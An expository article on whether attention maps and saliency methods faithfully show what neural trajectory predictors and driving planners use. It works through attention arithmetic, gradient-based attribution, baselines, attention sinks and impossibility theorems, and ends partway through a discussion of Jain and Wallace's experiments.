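# Do attention maps and saliency overlays show what trajectory predictors use?

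## Trajectory predictors, the overlays used to explain them, and what faithful means

Trajectory prediction means estimating where a road user will move over the next few seconds, given its past motion and surroundings. A self-driving car needs these estimates for nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians so that its planning software can rule out paths that could end in a collision. Neural networks lead the public benchmarks for this task, but they are hard to inspect because they turn inputs into a path using millions of learned numbers, hardly any of which means anything to an engineer on its own.

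Researchers therefore often publish an overlay with the prediction, a picture of the street scene with some cars, pedestrians or patches of road in stronger colours. Readers take the stronger colours to mark what mattered to the network. The overlay may be an attention map, which shows weights the network computes while making its prediction, or a saliency map, which shows scores calculated separately afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether either map shows what the network used.

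The dispute concerns two types of driving network. Trajectory predictors forecast the future positions of road users, while planners output the path and speed their own vehicle should follow. The two share much of their architecture, but a finding about a planner is only indirect evidence about a predictor.

### From a street scene to a set of paths

A delivery van is approaching a junction in a lane whose markings allow it to go straight on or turn left. A pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing just before the junction. Two cars are slowing down in the next lane, and a cyclist is riding the other way on the far side of the street. The van is the target agent, meaning the road user whose future path the network has to predict. The other road users are its neighbours.

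The network receives a second or two of past positions for every agent, often with speed and heading, and usually a detailed map of lanes, crossings and stop signs. It returns several possible paths for the van, each with a probability. In *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, a survey of the field, Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of lane to explain that one path is not enough, because both manoeuvres are plausible until the driver signals and a network that had to choose one would often be badly wrong. Networks are commonly allowed six paths per agent. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026), for example, reports results in that format on Argoverse 2, a large public benchmark.

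In symbols, the network learns the distribution

$$P\left(X^{i}_{t+1:t+\Delta t} \mid X^{1:n}_{t-h:t}\right),$$

the future of agent $i$ over the next $\Delta t$ time steps, given the last $h$ steps of all $n$ agents. The notation comes from Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, who also describe a structure that most predictors share. A history encoder compresses each agent's past positions into a list of numbers, its representation. An interaction module does the same for pairs of agents, such as van and pedestrian, and pools the results over all neighbours. A decoder then turns the van's own history and the pooled interaction features into future paths.

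Current designs keep these parts and combine them mostly through attention. The network in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) puts one feature vector for each agent and one for each lane segment in a single list, then applies attention across the whole list. *LAMP* (2026) builds on an encoder that limits attention to the nearest elements of the scene. Its decoder starts from a set of queries, each representing a possible intention, and each query uses its own attention to gather information from the agents and the map. Attention therefore occurs at several points between the input and the predicted path, each with its own weights.

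Three error measures recur in this literature. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between a predicted path and a reference path. With several predictions per agent, minADE takes the closest one. For a single target agent, with predicted positions $\hat{y}_t$, reference positions $y_t$ and $T$ future time steps,

$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_t-y_t\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k\le K}\;\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^{(k)}_t-y_t\rVert .$$

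Suppose the van turns left, and the best of the six predictions is a left turn that runs 0.6 metres off on average. Then minADE is 0.6 metres, even if the network gave that turn a probability of one in twenty. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) does penalise such misplaced confidence. It is $-\log q(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the probability the network assigned to what really happened. Treating the left turn as a single outcome, a probability of 0.05 costs 3.0 and a probability of 0.8 costs only 0.22. (Real predictors spread a probability density over positions, but the logic is the same.)

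ADE measures prediction error when the reference path is the van's recorded path, but when the reference is the network's own output for a slightly altered scene, it measures how far the alteration moved the output. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, 2026), a study of a planner, uses ADE in the second way. Much of the later evidence depends on this distinction.

### What an attention weight does

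The simplest way to pool neighbours is to average them, so that pedestrian, cars and cyclist all get equal shares. Attention replaces the equal shares with shares that the network computes afresh for every scene:

$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad z_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j .$$

Here the query $q_i$ is the van's representation multiplied by a learned matrix. The network computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each input $j$ by multiplying that input's representation by two other learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The dot product of query and key is a matching score. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. If the scaled scores are 2 for the pedestrian, 1 for the nearer car and 0 for the cyclist, and there are no other inputs,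 the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The pedestrian's value vector then gets about two-thirds of the weight in $z_i$.

An attention weight is the proportion of one input's value vector that goes into another element's representation at one point in the network. When Lusvarghi and Gozalvez call a weight a "contribution", they mean how strongly information from an object enters the output's representation, not the object's causal effect on the output.

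An attention map also depends on which weights are drawn. PlanT 2.0, the planner in their study, has eight layers with eight attention heads each. A head is a parallel copy of the attention mechanism with its own learned matrices, so one driving scene yields 64 tables of weights, and whoever draws the map must pick one or combine them. *GContextFormer* (2025), which presents a vehicle predictor, averages over heads when it colours candidate motions. Other papers use only the last layer or add up all the tables. Two people can therefore draw different maps of the same network in the same scene without either making a mistake.

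### Scores computed after the prediction

Saliency methods do not need an attention layer. Most of them explain a single number, but a set of paths contains dozens, so the analyst first picks one, such as the van's sideways position after three seconds or the probability of the left turn. The map can differ depending on which number the analyst picks.

Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the chosen number with respect to every input value. A large derivative means the number is sensitive to small changes in that input. For a camera image, this gives a score per pixel. When the input is a list of agents, the analyst can sum the absolute derivatives over each agent's past positions to get a score per agent.

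Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks, which turn an image into a stack of coarse grids, each with high values where some learned pattern occurs. For each grid, the method averages the derivatives of the output with respect to the grid's cells and uses that average as the grid's weight. It then adds up the weighted grids, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image. The resulting heatmap is too coarse to separate a pedestrian from the crossing underneath.

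Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output value and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the inputs. Each unit passes its share to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. The total stays roughly constant from layer to layer. There are several rules for calculating the proportions, and they produce different maps.

Integrated gradients compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image or an agent standing still. The method moves from baseline to input in small steps, averages the derivative of the output $f$ along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

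$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x'+a(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,da .$$

The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, so every score is relative to the baseline. A pedestrian's score measures something different when the baseline is a stationary pedestrian than when it is an empty pavement.

Some saliency methods skip derivatives altogether. They cover or alter part of the input and record how far the output moves.

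### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction* (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2024) quotes the international standard ISO 22989, which defines explainability as a system's property of expressing important "factors influencing a decision" in a way that humans can understand. A picture can be easy to understand without showing the important factors that influenced the decision.

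*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in explanations of language models. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An overlay only scores each input, so it is faithful if those scores match what the output depends on.

An overlay showing the pedestrian in the van's scene in bright red would convince a driver, even if the network had ignored the pedestrian and only extrapolated the van's own braking. An overlay smeared across the kerb and the cyclist would look like nonsense, but it might accurately show what the network uses. *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models* (2024), which studies planners that steer from camera images in the CARLA driving simulator, notes that a model can drive perfectly while its maps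 remain "far from human-readable". The paper makes the maps more intuitive by training the model's attention to resemble saliency maps prepared in advance. This training may also change what the network uses, but a more intuitive map doesn't prove that it has.

Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical explanation system to show that human reactions can badly mislead. The system highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions, because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct answers, even though every highlight is unfaithful to the model's reasoning. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of the explanation. It should not use human labels of what should have mattered either, since a faithful method must also explain a model's mistakes.

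Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions behind the tests of faithfulness in use. The first is that models that make the same predictions reason alike, so a method that explains two such models differently has failed. The second is that a model reasons similarly when similar inputs lead to similar predictions, so its explanations for those inputs should be similar too. The third is stronger, and heat maps rely on it. It holds that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, and so can have its own score. If that is true, one can test a map by erasure, since deleting the parts it ranks highest should change the output and deleting those it ranks lowest should not. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and traffic gives good reason for caution, since a pedestrian matters much more at a crossing than behind a fence.

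They also think that judging an explanation as either faithful or unfaithful is too strict. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs. That seems right for driving, where an overlay that works on an empty straight road but fails at junctions still has some use, provided people know where it fails.

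### Three things that "importance" can mean

Testing an overlay requires another measure of importance to compare it with, but the driving literature uses "important" loosely. It can mean that removing an agent changes the network's output, that removing it changes the network's accuracy, or that the driver whose path is being predicted would have behaved differently had the agent not been there.

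Suppose the van brakes for the pedestrian and then stops at a red light, which the predictor's inputs do not include.

The pedestrian influenced the van's driver, who was already braking during the second that the network observed. The network extrapolates from that braking, so removing the pedestrian from its input changes neither the six predicted paths nor their accuracy.

A van and two cars in the next lane are slowing for the same red light, and the van's driver is ignoring the cars. The network, however, has learned from its training data that vehicles near a junction tend to slow down together. Removing the cars from the input makes it predict a higher speed for the van and increases its error. The cars therefore affect both the network's output and its accuracy, even though they have no causal influence on the van.

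The cyclist doesn't affect the van either. Removing the cyclist from the scene moves the network's best path from half a metre right of the van's true course to half a metre left of it. The output moves by a metre, but the error stays the same.

If removing an agent leaves the output unchanged, that agent cannot affect accuracy, because the error depends only on the output and the recorded path. But an agent can change the output without affecting accuracy, especially under minADE, where five of the six paths can shift without changing the score. An agent can also reduce accuracy. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) reports that many neighbours make a predictor's forecasts worse.

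Different studies measure different things under similar names. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define an object's relevance as its impact on the planner's output. Makansi and colleagues measure what each input adds to a predictor's performance, and explicitly not its effect on the output. They use the Shapley value, which is an input's average contribution over all subsets of the other inputs. Jost and colleagues also attribute accuracy, and compare their results with annotators' labels of agents as causal or non-causal for the target, which are meant to capture influence in real traffic. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez list further definitions from driving research, such as whether failing to detect an object could lead to a collision, or whether a human driver would stop or change lane for it. A safety engineer could reasonably want to know these things, but they do not describe the network.

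*HUMOF* (2025), which forecasts human motion, compares attention weights with a dataset's record of which object each person interacts with. In 83.85 per cent of samples, that object was among the three scene elements with the highest attention, against 10.56 per cent by chance. The weights therefore carry information about the real interaction. But the label describes the person's behaviour, and the comparison doesn't show whether the forecast would change if the object were removed, which is what matters for an overlay meant to explain the network.

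### Overlays as explanations, overlays as approximations

Critics sometimes underrate the case for reading attention maps as explanations. The network multiplies by the attention weights to reach its prediction, so obtaining them requires no extra computation. A neighbour whose weight is near zero in every head and layer contributes very little directly to the van's representation. If the architecture lets agents exchange information only through attention, the weights are a natural place to look for who influenced whom.

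Papers on driving and pedestrian prediction have for years presented attention maps as explanations of what their models do. *Reason induced visual attention for explainable autonomous driving* (2021) presents them as a way to greatly improve the explainability of driving models. *GContextFormer* uses its attention weights to explain which neighbour "drove the prediction". For pedestrian prediction, Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle (2025), in *VISTA*, describe their maps of who attends to whom as "a clear window into the model's social reasoning". In support, they cite collision rates, which fell from 2.14 per cent for a strong earlier model to 0.03 per cent for theirs on a dataset of dense crowds. This is good evidence that the network coordinates its pedestrians well, but much weaker evidence that a given map singles out the right neighbour, since a network could avoid collisions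 just as well with misleading maps.

Others treat an overlay as a rough approximation that needs testing before anyone relies on it. Jacovi and Goldberg regard a heat map as a claim about which inputs matter, and they hold "inherently interpretable" mechanisms such as attention to the same standard as explanation methods applied afterwards. In driving, the best-known review, *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems* (Zablocki and colleagues, 2021), covers networks that learn to drive from camera images by imitation. It describes the limits of saliency methods and the doubts about attention maps. In a later talk, *Explaining vision-based driving models* (2025), Zablocki says saliency maps are easy to compute and show where the model looks, but still need interpreting and are "not always faithful". His summary table, however, lists input attribution as simply unfaithful,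 which is harsher than the graded view that Jacovi and Goldberg recommend.

Jost and colleagues doubt that attention shows what trajectory predictors use, largely because of earlier experiments with language and image models. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez conclude from their own experiments with a planner that attention gives a correlational rather than causal indication of relevance. They also acknowledge two earlier studies of PlanT planners that found attention a good guide to safety-critical objects. Those studies checked attention against a rule-based driver's ability to avoid collisions and against human annotations, so the supportive and sceptical studies were partly measuring different kinds of importance.

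*Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes the criticism of saliency furthest. It cites cases in which Grad-CAM highlighted road edges that the driving network never used, and warns of a "false sense of security". It proposes a network that produces a verbal rationale in the same pass as the driving action, arguing that this removes any mismatch between the two. That doesn't follow, because a network can generate an action and an unrelated sentence in one pass. In Zablocki's table, driving models that are explainable by design are also listed as unfaithful.

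## Why an attention weight or a gradient can differ from a feature's effect

An input's attention weight can differ from its effect on the predicted path because the value vectors and later layers also shape that effect. Gradients can differ from a feature's effect for other reasons, mainly because they measure only the response to tiny changes in the input. Researchers worked out most of the mathematics on language and image models, but it holds for any network with the same kinds of layer, including trajectory predictors and planners.

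### Large weights on small values

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, $z=\sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. Neighbour $j$ contributes a vector of length $\alpha_j\lVert v_j\rVert$, so a large weight on a small value vector adds little to the sum. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed this out for language models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They measured how much it matters in one such model, BERT, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

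Earlier studies had found that BERT gives a lot of attention weight to full stops, commas and the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these tokens tend to have short value vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and full stops, so tokens with heavier weights tended to have shorter vectors. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and lengths typically stayed within about 22 per cent of the average. An attention map of BERT is therefore badly misleading about how much separators add to a head's output, and much less misleading about ordinary words. The problem is worse in some heads than in others, and in the head with the most variable lengths, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

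Direction matters too, because two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors in one score:

$$c_j=\alpha_j\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert z\rVert}\,\cos(z,v_j).$$

These scores add up to 1, as attention weights do, but they can also be negative or greater than 1. A score is negative when the input's contribution has the opposite sign from the total, and greater than 1 when other inputs partly cancel that contribution.

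### A worked example with three neighbours

Suppose one head in the van's predictor pools three neighbours, A, B and C. To keep the arithmetic short, let each value be a single number, the sideways shift of the van's path in metres, with positive numbers to the left. (Real value vectors have many entries and no units.)

| Neighbour | Attention weight | Value | Contribution | Change in output if deleted |
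|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 m | 0.07 m | +0.63 m |
| B | 0.20 | 2.0 m | 0.40 m | −0.41 m |
| C | 0.10 | −1.0 m | −0.10 m | +0.15 m |

The output is 0.07 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.37 metres. An attention map would show A in by far the strongest colour, but A adds only 0.07 metres. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's terms, A's share of the output is 19 per cent, B's is 108 per cent and C's is −27 per cent.

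Deleting A raises B's weight to 0.67 and C's to 0.33, because the remaining weights must still add up to 1. The output becomes 1.00 metre, a change of 0.63 metres. A contributed almost nothing itself, but it held weight that would otherwise have gone mostly to B. So although A has the highest attention weight and the smallest contribution of the three neighbours, deleting it changes the output the most.

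Engineers who work on the memory use of language models have derived the general rule. These models store a key and a value for every earlier token, and deleting the least useful ones saves memory, so it pays to know what each deletion would do. As *DropKV* (2026) proves, deleting input $j$ shifts the output by

$$\Delta_j=\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(z-v_j).$$

An earlier derivation in *CAOTE* (2025) also shows that taking values into account can change which token to delete. Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, conclude from an equivalent formula that a token matters only if its weight is non-negligible and its value differs from the head's current output.

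Their second condition can reverse the example. If A's value rises from 0.1 to 1.0 metre and nothing else changes, the output becomes 1.0 metre, and A contributes 0.70 metres of it, more than any other neighbour. But deleting A doesn't change the output, because B and C alone also average 1.0 metre. The attention map therefore has the neighbours in the right order for contribution and the wrong order for deletion, whereas with the original numbers it had the right order for deletion and the wrong order for contribution.

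Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, rank tokens by direct contribution and note that this differs from the exact effect of removing them. Other papers are less careful about this difference, which affects how much their tests prove. Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed tokens from four language models and found that their contribution weights identified the critical tokens best and raw attention did worst. However, they removed a token by setting its value to zero and leaving the attention weights in that layer unchanged. In the example, that would change the output by −0.07, −0.40 and +0.10 metres, which are the contributions with their signs reversed, so their test favours measures of contribution. They also left attention-absorbing tokens out of the removals, because deleting those does disproportionate damage. Raw attention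 might have done better in a test that deleted tokens and let the weights readjust.

A third question is how the output would respond if a neighbour changed slightly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives the exact gradient for a text classifier with one attention layer. The gradient has two parts, both proportional to the attention weight. One reflects the change in the input's own value, and the other reflects weight moving between inputs. In the example, a small increase in a neighbour's matching score moves the output at a rate of $\alpha_j(v_j-z)$, which is −0.19 metres per unit of score for A, +0.33 for B and −0.14 for C. By the size of this rate, B ranks first, A second and C third. The signs also matter because an attention map cannot show that one neighbour pushes the path left and another pushes it right.

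Asking what the model "used" therefore makes little sense without specifying one of these quantities. An engineer worried that the van's sensors might miss a cyclist needs to know the effect of deleting the cyclist from the input. Someone tracing how the network built up a particular path needs contributions, and someone worried about small errors in measured positions needs gradients.

### Weights that must add up to one

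Softmax weights sum to 1 in every scene, even if no neighbour matters. *Social Ways* (2019), a pedestrian predictor, scores each neighbour using distance, bearing and how close the two people would come if both kept walking at their current velocity. It then applies softmax over the neighbours only, so if there is just one other person in the scene, that person's weight is exactly 1, whether they are a metre away or on the far side of a square. Later layers may learn to filter out a distant person, but the attention map would still show that person at full weight.

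Networks that can put spare weight on something harmless usually learn to do so. Language models often put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proved that one simple task requires a sink. The network must output the average of the preceding inputs when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. In any one-layer softmax network that does this accurately enough, nearly all the weight at positions without the trigger falls on the first token. In deeper networks, at least one layer must have such a sink at some position. Attention without the sum-to-one rule can solve the same task with no sink. The task is artificial, but it resembles that of a predictor's interaction module, which should react when somebody steps into the road and otherwise leave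 the forecast unchanged.

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that adding 1 to the softmax denominator cut the first token's share of attention from 65 per cent to 3.3 per cent. With that change, a lone pedestrian with a matching score of −3 would get a weight of 0.05 instead of 1. All the weights could then be low when nobody matters, but they would still leave out the value vectors.

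Some sinks do carry information. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, distinguish two kinds in image models. A head can switch itself off by attending to an input whose value is close to zero, or it can attend to an input with an ordinary value and so pass the same message to every part of the image. In an attention map, both appear as one input that everything else attends to. For a head that switches itself off, they proved a limit on the size of the value. If the sink gets at least $1-\epsilon$ of the weight, the head's output is no longer than $\delta$ and no value is longer than $V$, then

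$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}.$$

The sink's value vector can have a length of at most about 0.06 when the sink receives 95 per cent of the attention weight, the output has a length of at most 0.01, and no value vector is longer than 1.

Fesser and colleagues then intervened on trained image models. For the switched-off heads, setting the sink's value to zero made little difference to the image's final representation, but removing the attention to the sink was disruptive. Neighbour A likewise had a tiny contribution and a large deletion effect, but these image models were not designed to show that pattern.

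### Mixing across layers, and the path around attention

At the first attention layer, the cyclist's representation contains only the cyclist's own history. After that layer, it also contains information about the pedestrian, the cars and the van. Suppose for simplicity that it is now 60 per cent cyclist and 40 per cent pedestrian. If the van's attention weights in the second layer are 0.5 on the cyclist and zero on the pedestrian, a fifth of the information added to the van's representation still comes from the pedestrian, even though the attention map shows no weight there.

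Abnar and Zuidema (2020) regard raw attention weights as unreliable because information from different inputs mixes across layers. Their paper, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposes tracing the weights back through the layers with methods such as attention rollout. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) measures this mixing in language models and confirms that it is heavy, although each representation keeps some of its original identity.

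It keeps that identity partly because residual connections add a layer's input to its output. The van's updated representation is $x+z$, where $x$ is the layer's input and $z$ is what attention gathered. If $x$ corresponds to a shift of 3.0 metres, the three neighbours' 0.37 metres make up only 11 per cent of the total. Attention weights describe how a head divides up $z$, but not how large $z$ is relative to $x$.

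In BERT-style language models, mixing through attention often has only a small effect on a token's representation. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, included the residual connections in their analysis and found that this effect was smaller than researchers had assumed. *GlobEnc* (2022) builds on this result and describes the models as preserving each token's representation more than mixing it with others. Where mixing is small, a later-layer weight on the cyclist mostly reflects information from the cyclist itself, which partly offsets the problem of mixing. But the whole attention map may then describe only a minor part of the calculation.

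Different sets of attention weights can also produce the same output. In the worked example, weights of 0 for A, 0.457 for B and 0.543 for C would give the same 0.37 metres, and a map of those weights would leave A out. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same output when a head has more inputs than dimensions. A junction with many agents and lane segments can easily meet that condition. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that removes the ambiguity while keeping weights that add up to 1.

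This is easy to overstate, because the network computed one particular set of weights and the alternatives are hypothetical. The alternatives also have different deletion effects, so they are not interchangeable descriptions of the network. Jain and Wallace searched for such alternative weights in language models, and their well-known experiments drew similar objections.

### Saturation and the choice of baseline

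Gradient saliency misses an input's effect where the output has stopped responding to changes in that input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced integrated gradients, illustrates this with $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger $x$.

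Let $x$ be the pedestrian's position, with 0 for far away, 1 for the kerb and 2 for the middle of the crossing, and let $f$ be the van's predicted slowdown in metres per second. When the pedestrian is in the middle of the crossing, the predicted slowdown is 1, all of it due to the pedestrian. The derivative is 0, because another step forward would not change the prediction. A gradient map would therefore leave the pedestrian blank, even though the pedestrian's effect is largest here.

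Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the derivative between a baseline and the input. With a baseline of $x=0$, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second, so the average of 0.5 multiplied by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. With a baseline of $x=1$, the derivative is 0 all the way, so the score is 0. Both scores are correct, because the pedestrian accounts for the whole slowdown compared with an empty crossing ($x=0$) but none of it compared with a pedestrian waiting at the kerb ($x=1$). If an overlay's baseline isn't stated, viewers have to guess which comparison it shows.

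Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the output is close to zero, but trajectory prediction has no obvious one. The van still has a predicted path when every neighbour is removed, and a stationary van is itself a meaningful traffic situation. Transformers, which are built from attention layers, pose a further difficulty. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) argues that other heads and the residual connections stay active at the usual baselines, so the network is not in a neutral state there. This can shift the scores and make them hard to compare across inputs.

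Methods that alter the input have the same problem. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on many copies of an input, each with some words randomly replaced by a placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues show that in their one-layer model, LIME gives a word a score close to zero if the word's weighted value is similar to the placeholder's, however much the word contributes to the output.

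Even with an agreed baseline, methods can give different results when inputs interact. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. The inputs could be two gaps, with a van able to advance only as far as the smaller one allows. Integrated gradients gives the smaller gap all the credit for the output of 1, while a Shapley-based method gives each gap half. Deletion gives each gap full credit, because closing either one while leaving the other open reduces the output to zero. The three methods measure different things, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between the first two "somewhat subjective".

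### The impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and Shapley values have two attractive properties. They are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline value. They are also linear, so if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that methods with both properties can fail badly at predicting how a model would behave if its input changed, which people often use them to do.

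Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees the scores for one input and has to choose between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour nearby. For example, the predicted slowdown might increase or decrease when the pedestrian comes slightly closer. The user may apply any decision rule to the scores. They proved that if the scores are complete and linear, the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true and its worst-case chance when the second is true add up to at most 1. Guessing at any fixed rate without using the scores also gives a total of 1. Someone who answers "increases" 70 per cent of the time, for instance, has chances of 0.7 and 0.3. The proof assumes only that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet.

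An example with one input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the pedestrian's position be $x=2$, and take two predictors that both output a slowdown of 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=2$. The first predictor's output rises steadily by 0.5 per unit of $x$. The second's rises to 1.5 at $x=1$ and then falls by 0.5 per unit. Any complete method must give the pedestrian a score of 1 in both. But if the pedestrian moves to $x=2.2$, the first predictor's slowdown rises to 1.1 and the second's drops to 0.9. The score depends on the outputs at the baseline and at $x=2$, while the user wants to know the slope at $x=2$. With several inputs, linearity makes it possible to construct the same kind of example for one input at a time.

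The theorem covers the worst case over a whole class of models, so it does not show that integrated gradients is misleading for any particular trained predictor, which may behave much more regularly than the second predictor. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, because they are not complete, and they do recover the direction of very small changes (here +0.5 and −0.5). It does not apply to attention weights either, because they are neither complete nor linear, but this does not make them a better guide, since they are not meant to measure a change in output.

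Bilodeau and colleagues also note that once users have decided exactly what they want to know, they can query the model repeatedly and observe its output. This is practical for a trajectory predictor, whose input is a short list of positions. To see what happens if the pedestrian stands half a metre closer, an engineer can change the pedestrian's position and run the network again. Makansi and colleagues and Jost and colleagues use Shapley values to answer a specific question about accuracy, and the theorem does not undermine that use. It does rule out reading those values as a general guide to how a small change in the scene would affect a forecast.

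Inputs that move together, which are common in traffic, pose another problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves, with the help of the proof checker Lean, that no method can rank every feature faithfully and stably if some features are collinear, meaning that one is a linear function of another. The order of such a pair is effectively random. The two cars braking side by side for the same red light are close to being such a pair, so a map that shows one in red and the other in pale yellow may reflect little more than chance. Caraker and colleagues resolve the conflict by averaging Shapley-based scores over an ensemble of models.

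### How large the gap is in practice

Some theoretical results support using attention to identify important inputs. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a small two-layer attention model trained to classify sequences. If every sequence contains a single important token, the trained model must select all the important tokens. In general it may also select irrelevant ones, but the paper gives conditions under which it selects only the important ones. Lopardo and colleagues find that the gradient in their one-layer model is roughly proportional to the attention weight, which is a reason to expect some agreement between the two. They warn that this may not hold in deeper networks. A scene in which only one neighbour matters, processed by one or two layers, is also much simpler than a busy junction processed by a modern predictor.

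Two studies of language models differ on how much the neglected factors matter. In Cunningham and Muça Cirone's removal tests, adding the length and direction of the values to raw attention improved the ranking of tokens at every step. Bilal and colleagues wanted to identify which stored tokens a language model would need for its answer. They got most of their improvement from computing attention while the model generated an answer instead of while it processed the prompt. Scoring tokens by the effect of deleting them added only a little. The two studies had different aims and measures of success, and neither involved traffic.

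How much an attention weight or a gradient differs from a feature's effect depends on numbers that a trajectory predictor learns in training, so equations alone cannot determine it. The values of 0.1 and 2.0 metres in the worked example are invented. A real predictor might have learned values like these for every crowded junction or for none, and neighbours might account for most of a predicted path or for a few centimetres of it. Finding out requires changing a trained network's input and measuring how far the predicted path moves.

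## Experiments on language and image models that began the dispute

Researchers first altered trained networks to test their overlays in 2018 and 2019, using models that classify text and images.

### Attention compared with gradients and deletions

A common text classifier of the time was the BiLSTM with attention. It processes a text in both directions, so each word's representation reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these representations, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained such networks on eight classification datasets and two question-answering datasets, including film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient and with its leave-one-out score, which is the change in the prediction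 when that word is deleted.

They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For film reviews, which averaged 179 words, attention had a τ of 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. Ignoring ties, 0.37 means that attention and gradients put just over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half expected by chance. For newsgroup posts about hockey or baseball, τ was only around 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed with each other considerably better than either did with attention, except on one dataset.

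The correlation between attention and gradients depended heavily on the encoder. On film reviews, it rose to about 0.65 when Jain and Wallace replaced the BiLSTM with a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. They suspect it was lower with the BiLSTM because the model then computes attention over representations that already combine many words, as described in the previous section.

Kendall's τ also counts pairs of irrelevant words, whose order means nothing. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that this noise should have lowered the other correlations too. That is a good answer, though they concede that attention might still agree with the other measures on the few most important words. They also don't treat gradients or deletions as ground truth.

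### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then froze the trained networks and changed the attention weights directly. In one test they shuffled the weights among the words of a text 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In another they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the originals $\hat\alpha$ that hardly changed the prediction $\hat y$. For a single alternative, the search is

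$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12\sum_c\left|\hat y_c(\tilde\alpha)-\hat y_c(\hat\alpha)\right|\le\epsilon .$$

The sum runs over the possible answers $c$. The value of $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of weights are, from 0 for identical sets to 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For example, swapping the weights of two words, 0.9 and 0.1, gives a JSD of 0.37.

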